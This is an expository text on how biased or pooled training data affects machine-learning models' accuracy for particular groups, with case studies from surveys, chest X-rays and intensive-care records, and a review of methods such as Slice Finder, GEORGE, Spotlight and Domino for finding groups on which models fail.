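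A small difference in response rates can produce such a correlation. If half of all voters support a candidate, and those supporters are 10% less likely than other voters to answer a survey, 47.4% of the answers will come from supporters, so the result will be 2.6 points too low. If more people answer in the same proportions, the figure stays at 47.4%, because the correlation grows with the sample and cancels the benefit of the extra answers. Meanwhile the calculated margin of error shrinks, so, as Meng points out, more data makes us more confident in the wrong answer.

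In 1936, the magazine *The Literary Digest* collected 2.3 million questionnaires and predicted the wrong result in the US presidential election, while the pollster George Gallup predicted the right one with about 3,000 people. *Impact of Biases in Big Data* (Glauner, Valtchev and State, 2018) uses this case to introduce the same problem in machine learning.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) applied Meng's formula to three surveys of American adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. One recruited people through Facebook and had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's survey had about 75,000 per round. By May 2021, these two overestimated the share of adults who had received a first vaccine dose by 17 and 14 percentage points respectively, compared with official counts. A survey by Axios and Ipsos with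 about 1,000 responses per round was off by 4.2 points, and its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's weekly responses gave no more information about national uptake than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would have.

Who answered explains part of the error. Even after weighting, the Facebook survey underrepresented people without a college degree by nearly 20 percentage points and had only about half as many Black and Asian adults as it should have. In the Census Bureau's survey, 39% of people with no more than a high-school education said they had been vaccinated, compared with 67% of people with a postgraduate degree. But the Census Bureau adjusted for education and race, and its estimate was still 14 points off. The rest of the error must come from some other difference between people who answered and people who didn't,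 or from inaccurate answers.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) reports a similar result from India, where the international version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, was less accurate than another survey with 2,700.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defended the American Facebook survey, which they had helped design. They agreed that it overestimated vaccination but said it was meant to track changes and compare places. A constant bias does little harm to such comparisons, so the survey could be useful for them even if it was almost worthless for estimating the vaccination rate itself. By early May 2021, its ranking of the states by vaccination rate correlated at 0.8 with the official ranking. Even on 27 March, when the two rankings agreed much less, it would have taken a random sample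 of nearly 4,000 people to rank the states as accurately.

### What carries over to training

Meng's formula is about estimating averages, and Meng left predictions for individuals to a later paper. The formula doesn't give a model's error on a group. Whether the same problem arises in training depends on what makes an example more likely to enter the data set.

If who ends up in the data depends only on features the model can see, a flexible model can still learn the right answers. Suppose few people without a degree take part in a survey, but those who do are typical of that group. The model learns about the group more slowly because it has fewer examples, but it is not permanently biased.

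If whether people respond depends on the answer itself, more data of the same kind won't help. Suppose that half of the people of a certain age, job and education are vaccinated, and that vaccinated people are twice as likely to respond. Two thirds of the responses will then come from vaccinated people. A model that fits the data perfectly will predict a 67% probability that such a person is vaccinated, however many responses the team collects. If this happens in only one group, only that group's predictions will be wrong. As with one-sided labeling mistakes, a test set from the same source would not reveal the error.

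Researchers can correct such a bias if they know how the selection works. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) describes the main technique, weighting the training errors to reflect the people on whom the model will be used, which can correct the bias optimally if the weights are exact. *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples* (Laforgue, 2019) shows that when the functions describing the selection are available, a corrected training procedure can learn about as fast as if there had been no selection bias. A team that doesn't know a group exists is unlikely to know that the group's members enter the data differently.

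In these examples, extra biased data does not change the error, but adding biased data to better data increases it. Pooling the 1,000 responses from Axios and Ipsos with 250,000 from Facebook would have raised the error from 4.2 points to 16.9. Meng therefore advises giving small, high-quality sources far more weight than they would get based on size alone.

### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

Developers of medical models often pool data because no single hospital has enough. Pooling tends to help on average, and an earlier study found that training on X-rays from two sources improved average accuracy on patients from both. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked instead at the worst-served group.

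They used four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and treated each collection as one hospital. For every ordered pair of hospitals and each of nine diagnostic labels, they compared a network trained on the first hospital's images with one trained on both hospitals' images. They tested both networks on new images from both hospitals, which they divided into four groups by hospital and by whether the patient had the condition.

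The second hospital's images made the training data more like the test data, but worst-group accuracy still fell in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). When the researchers cut the combined training set to the original set's size, so that only its make-up changed, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of settings.

Their explanation is that pooling can create a spurious correlation that neither hospital's data contains. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection, MIMIC, and 1.3% of those in another, from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Within either collection, knowing the hospital doesn't help diagnose pneumonia, but in the combined data an image from MIMIC is about five times as likely to show it as one from the NIH. A network that can recognise the hospital can use this as a shortcut, making errors more likely for healthy patients at MIMIC and patients with pneumonia at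 the NIH.

Networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. Using only the central 8 by 8 pixels of an image, a network could distinguish MIMIC and a second collection from the NIH's and a fourth with 99.6% accuracy. Networks trained only to detect disease also picked up enough information to identify the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals that were not in their training data.

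The 43% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it counts every fall in accuracy, however small, and chance would produce a fall about half the time even if the second hospital's data made no difference. Some groups were also tiny. Only 0.31% of the images in the smallest collection show a collapsed lung, which leaves about 31 for testing, so one image changes that group's accuracy by about three percentage points.

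The pattern of the changes is more convincing. If a network uses the hospital as a shortcut, it should do better on patients for whom the shortcut gives the right answer and worse on the others. Both happened in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell. Harm was also more common when the second hospital had less of the disease than the first. That fits the shortcut explanation, but a lower rate of disease in the training data could also make a network less likely to classify any image as diseased, regardless of hospital.

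Adding data from another hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart but often reduced it for pneumonia, which was harder for the networks to detect. Compton and colleagues suggest that networks are more likely to rely on which hospital an image came from when the disease is hard to see.

They also tried discarding images of healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until the two hospitals' disease rates matched. Of the 47 settings where pooling had done harm, this improved on plain pooling in 45 but beat training on the first hospital alone in only 33. Of the 61 settings where pooling had helped, discarding images made results worse in 26. A team that adopted the method everywhere would therefore lose some of the benefit of the extra data.

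### The data addition dilemma

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe the choice a hospital faces when it has used all its own data. Adding another hospital's records would make the training set larger but less like the patients the hospital will use the model on. This difference between the training data and the data a model is applied to is called distribution shift.

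A lemma by Shen and colleagues gives a condition under which adding a source makes the training data less like the test data. The new source must differ from the test data by more than the enlarged training set does, with enough margin to allow for differences between sources that can partly cancel out when mixed. The lemma concerns only the distance between the training and test data, so it doesn't prove that the model's error rises. Earlier theorems show that a greater distance raises the upper limit on the error, but the actual error may be well below that limit. Shen and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Hashimoto in which more data only ever reduced the average loss, even when the mix of sources matched the test data poorly.

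The researchers trained models to predict death using records from the 12 largest hospitals in a database of American intensive-care patients. They scored the models' overall performance on a scale where 0.5 again means chance and 1 means perfect. Adding hospital 443's data raised the score for hospital 243's patients by 0.08 and lowered the score for hospital 420's by 0.01. For hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the score from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

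Adding data had mixed effects on the worst-served groups. When hospital 199 added data from the three most similar hospitals, accuracy for its worst-served group fell from 75% to 50%, although overall performance improved. At hospital 443, the same strategy raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely reason for the fall at hospital 199. According to Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, 42 of that hospital's 2,529 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven. In a group that size, a drop of 25 percentage points means the model got about two more patients wrong.

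### Ethnic groups in intensive care

Tan and colleagues studied the same 12 hospitals to find out how extra data affects a model's results for patients of different ethnicities. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients and tested it on 400. They then added 1,000 patients from one of the other hospitals or, for comparison, 1,000 more from the same hospital. They did this with three types of model.

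At hospital 458, adding data from any source improved a simple linear model's accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but accuracy for patients recorded as "Other" fell almost every time. At hospital 420, accuracy improved overall and for white patients, while accuracy for Black and "Other" patients sometimes fell sharply, even when the extra patients came from hospital 420 itself. If that result is reliable, it shows that adding untargeted data from the same source can make a model less accurate for some groups.

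The estimates are too noisy to be sure the declines are real. "Other" patients made up about 5% of hospital 458's patients, or about 21 people in a test set of 400, so one patient shifts the group's result by nearly five percentage points. Averaging over five rounds of testing helps, but the hospital had only 132 such patients in all. The repeated declines at this hospital also aren't independent evidence, because every comparison used the same starting model. If that model happened to do unusually well on these patients, almost any change would look like a decline.

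A second data set, from a Boston hospital, has the same weakness. When the researchers added emergency patients to the training data for a model of urgent admissions, accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points for one group but barely changed overall. The paper lists this drop under Black patients in one table and under Asian patients in another. The urgent admissions included 17 Black patients and 12 Asian patients.

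### Three rules for choosing a source

Tan and colleagues tested three rules a team might use to choose a data source when it wants to help a particular group: choosing the source in which the group has the largest share, the source with the most members of the group, or the source whose patients from that group are most similar to the team's own. They measured similarity by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' patients apart, which is harder when the patients are alike.

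With the linear model, none of the rules had a statistically significant relationship with the change in a group's accuracy. The results were similar with a model built from decision trees. With a neural network designed for sequences of measurements, all three rules worked for Black patients but not for the other groups. The researchers conclude that the rules are unreliable.

That is a fair warning to anyone planning to depend on them, but it doesn't show that they are useless, because random error in the accuracy figures hides real relationships and each hospital had only a dozen possible sources to compare. Shen and colleagues had found that similarity helped predict how well a model trained at one hospital would perform overall at another. The correlation between a measure of difference and the change in performance was modest, at −0.30, but they could detect it because overall performance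 is much easier to measure than performance on a small group.

The researchers did find one measure that tracked changes in accuracy for the minority groups, which was the gap between the share of a group's patients for whom the model predicts the outcome and the share who actually have it. When a new source narrowed this gap, the group's accuracy tended to rise. Some of this relationship is arithmetic, because a model that predicts the outcome for 20% of a group when only 10% have it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. To calculate the gap, a team must train a model with each source and test it on labelled members of the group, so the gap can't guide data collection for an unidentified group.

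### Recalibration after training

The alternative to choosing data carefully is to adjust the model's predictions afterwards, which is called recalibration. Tan and colleagues used data from 200 more patients to learn a curve that converts each predicted probability into a corrected one. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of added data.

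| Group and method | Best source | Median source | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients, new data only | +4.2 | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| Black patients, with recalibration | +3.4 | +1.5 | −5.9 |
| "Other" patients, new data only | +6.1 | +1.2 | −3.4 |
| "Other" patients, with recalibration | +8.7 | +0.1 | −13.0 |
| White patients, new data only | +2.3 | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| White patients, with recalibration | +2.8 | +2.2 | +1.2 |

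In the paper's table, combining new data with recalibration gave better results in both the best and the worst cases for white patients only, although the text describes this improvement as holding on average. For the other two groups, recalibration made the worst case worse, and for "Other" patients the loss grew from 3.4 points to 13.0. This is likely because the method fits a single curve for everybody. White patients were the majority at 11 of the 12 hospitals, so a curve based on 200 patients would mostly reflect them.

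Tan and colleagues also conclude that choosing good data matters more than recalibrating, because the best source without recalibration usually beat the worst source with it. This comparison favours data selection because they picked the best source using the test results, and the best of a dozen noisy results will look good even if all the sources are equally useful. A hospital that had to choose a source in advance could not count on the gains in the first column.

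## How can the groups on which a model fails be found?

To choose data that will help a group of patients, developers need to know who is in the group. They can look for failing groups by hand, write programs that search for them, or get help from outsiders. Researchers designed several of these programs to solve a problem described in a medical study. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) showed that one diagnostic label can cover several kinds of case and that a network's accuracy can differ widely between them, which it called hidden stratification. The label "lung cancer", for instance, covers solid and partly solid tumours, some near the centre of the lung and some at its edge.

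### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

The best-known case in the study involves a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions, including collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed an existing network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain.

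The radiologist then recorded whether each collapsed lung in the test set had a drain, and 80% did. The network scored 0.87 for collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without, where 0.5 is chance. Patients without a drain have not yet been treated, and an untreated collapse can be fatal. A hospital that relied on the overall score would overestimate the network's performance on the patients who most need the diagnosis.

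The network had probably learned to treat the drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. The scores alone don't prove this, because the images with drains were also more numerous and probably more accurately labelled. But if the network did learn this shortcut, X-rays gathered in the same way would again mostly show drains, and the shortcut would keep working on most of the training data.

### Listing, reading and clustering

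Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways of finding the groups on which a model fails. In the one they call schema completion, the subclasses are listed in advance and labelled in the test set. They tried it on a network that detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures. After a radiologist labelled the fractures by type, they could see that the network had detected only about 90% of the 38 subtle ones. A professional body could agree on a list of subclasses for everyone to use, but this method can't reveal a group missing from the list, and new treatments can make the list out of date.

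The radiologist discovered the problem with drains through error auditing, which means reading through the model's errors. The auditor doesn't have to think of the group beforehand and only needs to label the groups that look suspicious. But the pattern has to be visible to a person, and a rare group may have too few errors for anyone to notice.

The third way is to have an algorithm group the images into clusters and then have a person examine the clusters with the most errors. The researchers applied k-means, a standard method for dividing examples into a chosen number of clusters, to the network's internal description of each collapsed-lung image. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same procedure did poorly on X-rays of bones and joints. The network was much better at recognising abnormal images that showed metal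 hardware than those that showed worn joints, yet hardware appeared in similar proportions of the two clusters, 29% and 26%.

### Slice Finder and recorded attributes

When a data set comes with a table of attributes, a program can do the listing. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built one called Slice Finder. It needs an audit set, meaning labelled examples that developers hold back from training and use to look for failing groups. It also needs the model's loss on each example and the recorded attributes, such as occupation or education. Its main search works like this:

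1. Divide numerical attributes such as age into ranges.
2. For each group that shares one attribute value, compare the average loss inside the group with the average loss on all other examples.
3. Report the group if the difference is both large and unlikely to be due to chance.
4. Split the groups that don't qualify by adding a second attribute, then a third, and stop when there are enough groups to show the user.

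To judge whether a difference is large, the program calculates an effect size:

effect size = √2 × (average loss inside − average loss outside) / √(variance inside + variance outside)

An effect size of 1 means that the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. Chung and colleagues demonstrated the idea on the census income data that Chen, Johansson and Sontag also used. The average loss was 0.35 overall, 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for people with doctorates. The effect sizes were 0.28 for men and 0.33 for people with doctorates. Both are below the threshold of 0.4 used in some of the experiments, so with that threshold the search would move on to combinations of attributes.

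Testing many groups produces false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent tests have a 34% chance of producing at least one. A team that tested all 77,520 combinations of four yes-or-no traits out of twenty could expect about 3,900 false alarms even if the model served every group equally well. Slice Finder therefore keeps an error budget. Each test uses part of the budget, and each confirmed discovery restores some of it.

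Each group has a definition, such as "men with a master's degree", so a developer can look for more of its members straight away. But the program can only combine recorded attributes. It would have missed the untreated lungs, since the X-ray collection had no column for drains. It also favours large groups, and a developer can't tell from a high loss what caused it. Part of the loss for men may be the noise that Chen and colleagues estimated, which more census records can't remove.

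### GEORGE and the model's own features

Photographs and recordings often have no useful attributes attached, but a neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called features, before it gives an answer, and similar inputs tend to get similar features. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, explain why these features should help reveal a failing group. The network's answer depends only on the features, so if two subclasses of one class had the same distribution of features, the network would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, and the larger the gap, the easier the subclasses are to separate.

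The GEORGE method requires class labels and access to the network's internal features, but no group labels. Developers train a network in the standard way, compress its features to a few dimensions, and cluster the examples of each class separately. The program sets the number of clusters and makes extra splits to detect small ones. The developers then train a second network by group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), using the clusters as group labels. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the labelled group with the highest loss.

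On Waterbirds, the collection of birds on matching and mismatched backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA's blond-hair task, where the worst group was blond men, it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%. The gain of up to 22 percentage points given in the paper's abstract comes from a Waterbirds experiment in which the rare groups were more common in the validation set, the examples used to choose which version of the network to keep. In the 2020 conference paper, Sohoni and colleagues had reported gains of up to 14 points.

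The clusters were more useful for retraining than for showing what was wrong. In every run on CelebA, some cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but blond men could make up as little as 14% of that cluster. A developer looking through such a cluster would see about six blond women for every man and might well not guess the problem. When the researchers clustered features from a network trained on a much broader collection of images, blond men made up at least 93% of the best cluster. Worst-group accuracy then reached 87.3%, close to the 89.3% achieved with true group labels. But these features gave worse results on the other data sets, and a team without group labels can't easily tell which features to use.

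GEORGE also found a group that the researchers were not looking for. In photographs of skin lesions, about half of the harmless lesions had a brightly coloured patch next to them, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the lesions without a patch further, into one cluster mostly of lesions that had needed a biopsy and others with hardly any. The network scored 0.957 overall and 0.875 on the biopsied lesions. Retraining barely changed the score on the biopsied lesions, which rose to 0.876. Doctors had also found these lesions hard to judge by eye, so the photographs may not contain enough information. A clinic that knew about the group could still set a more cautious threshold for such cases.

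GEORGE clusters each class separately, so it can't find a single group that spans classes, such as blurred photographs of every kind of bird. It can also miss a group that is too small to form its own cluster.

### Spotlight and regions of high loss

Spotlight can find groups that cut across classes. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search the whole feature space for one region where the average loss is as high as possible. They need only the features from the network's last hidden layer and the loss on each example. An example's weight depends on its distance from the centre of the region:

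weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

A larger τ makes the region smaller. The program adjusts the centre and τ to maximize the weighted average loss. It keeps the total weight above a minimum, typically 2% of the number of examples for images and 5% for other data, because otherwise the region could shrink to just the example with the highest loss. The search starts with a region that covers all the examples and gradually shrinks it. To find another region, the program lowers the losses of the examples it has already covered and searches again.

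In a network that labels faces by gender, the first five regions the search found contained faces in profile, young children, faces in shadow, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces, even though the search had no access to labels for age or race. In a model that sorts Amazon reviews into positive and negative, one region consisted of reviews in Spanish. The model classified nearly all of them as negative because its developers had trained it only on English, a problem they could act on immediately.

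The researchers also looked at the reviews with the highest individual losses. Most were mislabelled, such as a furious review with a five-star rating. A team that reads only the worst errors can therefore find bad labels but miss a group like the Spanish reviews.

Spotlight works poorly when a model relies on a spurious correlation. d'Eon and colleagues expect that a network trained on Waterbirds would arrange its features mainly by background, so a region could not isolate one type of bird. Waterbirds photographed on land, which the network often misclassifies, would sit among many landbirds that it classifies correctly, and the average loss there would stay low. GEORGE avoids this mixing by separating the classes first. Spotlight also requires people to work out what the images in each region have in common. On chest X-rays, the researchers recognised images with very high contrast or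 a letter "R" at the side, but without training in radiology they couldn't say what the images in each of the other regions shared.

### Domino and descriptions in words

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) designed *Domino* to name the groups as well as find them. It uses an embedding model, which turns an image into a list of numbers, much as the classifier does, but has also learned to give an image and a matching phrase similar numbers. CLIP is the best-known such model for ordinary photographs.

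Domino first computes an embedding for every image in the audit set. It then fits a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several groups, each with its own typical embedding, mix of true labels and mix of predictions. The likelihood of one example is the sum over all groups of

P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(label | group)^γ × P(prediction | group)^γ

and the program chooses the groups that make the whole audit set most likely. When γ is large, labels and predictions count for more, so each group tends to contain one kind of mistake, such as false alarms. When γ is small, the images in a group look more alike. To describe a group, Domino averages its embeddings, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase from a long list that best matches what is left. Suppose a bird detector gives false alarms on pictures of empty sky. The phrase might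 then be "sky".

Domino needs the classifier's predictions but not its internal features, so an outsider with ordinary access to a commercial product could run Domino on it. Domino also needs true labels, a suitable list of phrases, and an embedding model for the kind of data involved. It misses groups that differ only in ways the embeddings don't capture, and it gives misleading names to groups that no phrase on the list fits. In its developers' tests, Domino found 36% of the groups they had planted or selected.

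Eyuboglu and colleagues built those tests around three common reasons for failure: a group is rare in the training data, its members lack a feature that usually accompanies the label, or its labels contain more mistakes. Collecting more randomly sampled data adds examples slowly in the first case, repeats the misleading correlation in the second, and brings in more wrong labels in the third. Domino's description of a group doesn't include the reason for failure, so somebody has to find it before collecting more data.

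### Newer methods that explain in plain language

Later researchers have relied more on language models to explain failures. Bias-to-Text, reviewed in *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), writes captions for misclassified images and extracts keywords from the captions. *GH-ESD* (2025) describes a tool for object detectors, which are models that locate objects in pictures. A language model suggests circumstances in which the detector might fail, a second model finds matching cases, and a statistical test checks whether errors are more common in those cases. The tool can find a group that clustering would miss, but only if the language model suggests it and the audit set contains examples of it.

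DEXTER needs no data. It adjusts the prompt of an image generator until the pictures strongly trigger one of the classifier's answers, and then a language model describes what the pictures share. If the pictures for "waterbird" all showed lakes, a developer would suspect that the classifier was relying on the background. But without real examples, the developer couldn't tell how many birds the classifier gets wrong as a result.

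Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that when a separate language model describes a group of errors, the description may have little to do with why the classifier failed. Their method works only with concept bottleneck models, which first judge a list of understandable concepts (such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" for a skin lesion) and base the diagnosis on those judgements alone. The method finds the concepts that most affect the diagnosis of the misclassified examples, and clusters the examples by the model's judgements of those concepts. It then changes one concept at a time to find which ones most affect whether examples belong to a cluster, and uses those concepts to describe it. The explanation is based on the model's own calculation, but developers must build the model this way from the start and choose the concepts, so a cause missing from the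 list won't appear in any explanation.

### Medical images without patient records

Medical developers particularly need such methods. According to a review cited in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), fewer than 4% of AI medical devices approved in the United States came with information on race or ethnicity.

One way is to infer the missing records from the images. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CAPRA. Developers choose attributes in advance, such as age band, sex, type of camera or sharpness of focus, and train a model to predict each one from the image. They correct the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with real records. CAPRA then compares the classifier's performance across the inferred groups and gives most weight to attributes that it can infer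 reliably and that show large gaps. The largest gap was 18.2 percentage points between age bands on photographs of the retina, and 50.3 points between parts of the body on images of skin lesions. Most of the benefit on the retinal images came from having real records for 2% to 5% of the data.

CAPRA's groups have understandable names from the start, so its results are easier to act on than those of a plain clustering method. But it can't find a group outside the chosen list, or one defined by something that doesn't show in the image, such as a patient's income. Wrong guesses about which images belong to a group also make gaps in error rate look smaller. If a group has a 40% error rate, everyone else has 10%, and a quarter of the images assigned to the group don't belong to it, the group's measured error rate is 32.5%. On chest X-rays, CAPRA's groups agreed with the recorded values of the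 most important attribute for about 70% of images.

In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) clustered X-rays by how much of each image consists of coarse or fine detail, rather than by a network's features. They reasoned that training tends to remove irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners, from those features, which may then lack the detail that explains a failure. Performance varied more between these clusters than between random clusters of the same size and class mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. The differences didn't correspond to anything obvious in the images or the patients' demographics. A hospital could send images from the weak clusters to a doctor, but it would struggle to tell a supplier what kind of image it needed more of.

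Bissoto and colleagues tested a simplified form of Domino on 22,281 chest X-rays, using a network trained to detect an enlarged heart. They left the true labels out of the clustering, so a hospital could sort new images before anyone had diagnosed them, though it would still need labels to measure errors. The program produced 15 groups, and the network's accuracy on them ranged from 61% to 92%. Its accuracy on groups based on recorded information, such as age, race or the angle of the X-ray, ranged from 80% to about 95%. The researchers conclude that the discovered groups reveal larger gaps in accuracy.

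That conclusion depends heavily on one group, in which the network almost always diagnosed an enlarged heart and was right 61% of the time. The published figures imply that about six in ten of the network's positive diagnoses are correct across the whole test set. Any group made up almost entirely of positive diagnoses would therefore have an accuracy of about 60%, whatever else its members had in common. Without this group, accuracy ranges from 76% to 92%, which is about as wide as the range for recorded groups.

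The next-worst group is more informative. When the researchers looked at its images, they kept seeing pacemakers, which the data set's records did not list. They retrained the network with group DRO, using only membership of this group as a label, and then tested it on 200 images that other people had checked for pacemakers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sick and healthy patients, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With only 200 images, a rise that small could easily be due to chance. Still, the case shows that looking at a cluster's images can identify a group that a hospital can search for, such as patients with pacemakers.

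### Auditors, users and bounties

Outsiders have found important groups without any of these programs. Buolamwini and Gebru did so using only the outputs of commercial services on well-chosen photographs. An outside auditor may know things that the development team doesn't, and has less reason to avoid an embarrassing result. But the auditor must decide which groups to test, and usually can't see the training data that might explain a gap in performance.

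Users can report failures that nobody thought to test for, such as the misidentified celebrities. This works best when the mistake is obvious to the person it affects. People can see when their photograph has the wrong caption, but a patient whose collapsed lung goes undetected, or an applicant wrongly refused a loan, may never learn that the model made a mistake. Complaints also don't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar cases went well. A group that rarely uses the product, or rarely complains, will seem to have no problems.

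A company can also offer to pay a bounty to anyone who identifies a group on which its model does badly. This gives outsiders a reason to test groups that the company's staff would not have considered. The company then needs labelled examples from the proposed group to check the claim.

A program can choose which errors to show a person, who then judges whether they belong to the same group. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on toxicity detection. For several groups of comments, the method achieved competitive accuracy using only 2% to 10% of the labels for group membership.

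### From marked errors to a named group

Suppose a team has an audit set of 400 X-rays, all showing a collapsed lung, and its network missed 60 of them (15%). The team first compares miss rates across the recorded attributes, as Slice Finder would. The network missed the collapsed lung in 37 of 240 men (15.4%) and 23 of 160 women (14.4%), and the rates for older and younger patients are just as close, so the recorded attributes don't reveal a failing group.

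The team then clusters the images by the network's features, with this result:

| Cluster | Images | Missed | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 6 | 4% |
| B | 120 | 8 | 7% |
| C | 70 | 10 | 14% |
| D | 60 | 36 | 60% |

Cluster D contains more than half of the errors, but the team can't ask a hospital for more images like these until it can describe what they have in common. A radiologist compares its 60 images with a sample from the other clusters and notices that 51 of the 60 show no chest drain, which is unusual elsewhere. Because the cluster may not include every image without a drain, the radiologist then checks all 400 and finds 80, of which 29 are outside cluster D. The network missed 44 of the 80 lungs without a drain (55%) and 16 of the 320 with one (5%).

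The team picked this group because its error rate was high, so the 55% could be partly luck. To check, the team labels 400 new X-rays of collapsed lungs. The network misses 41 of the 78 without a drain (53%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way) and 17 of the 322 with one (5%), which confirms that the gap is real.

The cause of the errors could still differ from the one the group's name suggests. Doctors may leave small collapses to heal without a drain, so the network might be missing these cases because the collapses are small rather than because they lack a drain. To test this, the team can edit the drains out of some X-rays and see whether the network starts missing those collapses too. The team can also compare error rates for large and small collapses among patients without a drain.

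If removing the drains causes many new misses, the team knows what its training data lacks. It can count how many of its existing images show an untreated collapse, ask hospitals for X-rays taken before the drain went in, and use the 78 new test images to check whether the next version of the network does better.

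## How far can a search for failing groups be trusted?

In the collapsed-lung example, the search found a group that a radiologist could name and that was confirmed on new X-rays. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret. The model may have no failing group, or the search may have targeted the wrong kind of group, used too few test examples, or stopped too early.

### Why no search can cover every possible group

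Suppose a model misclassifies 50 out of 1,000 test examples. Those 50 examples are themselves a group, and the model's accuracy on it is zero. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument to show that a team without group labels can't guarantee good results for every possible group. Any classifier that makes mistakes has a group on which its accuracy is zero, and after retraining, any errors the new model makes form another such group.

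Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) had already made the same point in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They compared protecting such a group to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in one data set. No one can tell from a list of past errors which new cases the model will get wrong.

The guarantee improves only a little if it is limited to groups on which at least one of the available classifiers is always right. *Fair for All* (2020) shows that for some families of classifiers, no random mixture of them can guarantee every such group an accuracy above the group's share of the data, which for a small group might be 2%. For example, suppose the only available rules are "always answer yes" and "always answer no", and "yes" is correct for 30% of cases. A classifier that answers "yes" with probability p is right on a share p of the "yes" cases and 1 − p of the "no" cases. To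 beat both groups' shares, p would have to be above 30% and 1 − p above 70%, which is impossible because they add up to 100%.

In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models*, Alabdulmohsin and Lucic (2021) prove a related result about a model's decisions rather than its errors. They wanted decisions that don't vary with a sensitive attribute, such as sex, within any group. They show that if a model gives fixed yes-or-no answers, the population can always be split into two groups within which the decisions vary with the attribute. The only exceptions are when the model gives everyone the same answer or the data reveal nothing about the attribute. They conclude that developers have to know the groups in advance.

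Suppose a lender approves half of all women and half of all men, and the application form reveals each applicant's sex. One group could contain the approved women and the rejected men, and a second group everyone else. The lender has then approved every woman and no men in the first group, and every man and no women in the second.

Developers care about groups whose members share something recognisable before the model gives its answer, not groups such as "approved women and rejected men". Each search method depends on an assumption about what the members share. Slice Finder relies on recorded attributes to define the group, and GEORGE relies on its members having similar features inside the network. Jain and colleagues assume that the model's predictions for the group depend on different training examples from its other predictions. They estimate how much each training example affects each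 prediction and look for test cases with an unusual pattern. In their experiments, they set the suspect group at 35% of each class, so a failing group that made up 2% of a class would be at most about 6% of the suspects. If a method's assumption is wrong for a group, more test data won't help it find that group.

### Small groups and false alarms

A test set of 1,000 examples contains about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of cases. If the model's true error rate on the group is 20%, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 20), or about 9 percentage points. The model has a 7% chance of getting no more than one of the 20 wrong, which would put its measured error rate on the group at 5% or less. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so reducing it to 2 points takes 400 members of the group.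 A randomly collected test set would need 20,000 examples to include that many.

Searching through many groups also produces false alarms, about 50 for every 1,000 groups if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Some will look serious. If the model's true error rate were 5% in each of 1,000 groups of 20 people, two or three groups would show a rate of 25% or more by chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% chance of a false alarm by the number of tests, so each of the 1,000 groups is tested with a 0.005% chance of a false alarm. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it makes real failing groups harder to detect. A team can instead use its first test set only to shortlist groups, then test those groups on fresh examples, so that the correction has to cover only the shortlist. The table shows the chance of detecting a group with a 20%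 error rate when the rate for everyone else is 5%.

| Test | Errors needed | Chance of detecting the group |
|---|---|---|
| One group tested, 20 members | 4 | 59% |
| 1,000 groups tested with correction, 20 members each | 7 | 9% |
| Shortlist of 10 with correction, 20 new members each | 5 | 37% |
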